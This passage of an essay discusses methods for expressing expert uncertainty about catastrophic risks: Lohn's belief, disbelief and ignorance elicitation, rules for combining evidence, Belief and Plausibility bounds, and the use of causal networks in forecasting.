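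Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever remains out of 100% is ignorance. The answers may show that two experts who both say 25% disagree. One might have 25% certainty that a catastrophe will happen and 75% certainty that it won't, while the other might have 0.1% and 0.3%, and consider the remaining 99.6% unknown.

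Asking experts how much they don't know doesn't solve the problem of shared evidence. Suppose two experts each say that 70% of the matter is unknown to them, and they put their certainty of a catastrophe at 4.5% and 6%. If their evidence is independent, a standard rule for combining their answers raises the certainty of catastrophe to 7.8% and cuts the ignorance to 50%. If both have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different method, which gives 5.2% and leaves the ignorance at 70%. Using the first rule in that case would reduce the stated ignorance by 20 percentage points with no new evidence to justify it.

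This scheme can represent unknown dependence. If the forecaster trusts her four separate probabilities but knows nothing about the links, her Belief in "all four" is 0 and its Plausibility is 28.6%. The scheme works less well when she needs a single probability for a decision. Lohn calculates one by dividing the certainty that an event will happen by the total certainty for and against it. Here the result is zero (0 divided by 71.4%), even though the probability of the worst case could be as high as 28.6% if the risks are strongly linked. She would do better to test the decision at both 0 and 28.6%.

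Lohn acknowledges that the methods for combining evidence can produce strange results, that none is always best, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". He sees better communication as a stronger reason to use them than accuracy. They let a policymaker see whether a range is wide because the world is unpredictable or because nobody has studied the question, which matters because more research helps only in the second case.

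A forecaster can use a causal network to answer some questions that she can't answer with a single probability or a range. Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if people were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needed to deflect one. A government would make the same mistake if it cited a forecaster's low probability of a loss of meaning as a reason not to fund institutions, when her probability was low because she expected those institutions to cope. If her network has a separate variable for institutions, she can say what would happen if they failed. Her answer will still depend on how good her conditional probabilities are, and if she has left out an important variable, such as a war, varying the strength of the existing arrows won't reveal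 the omission.
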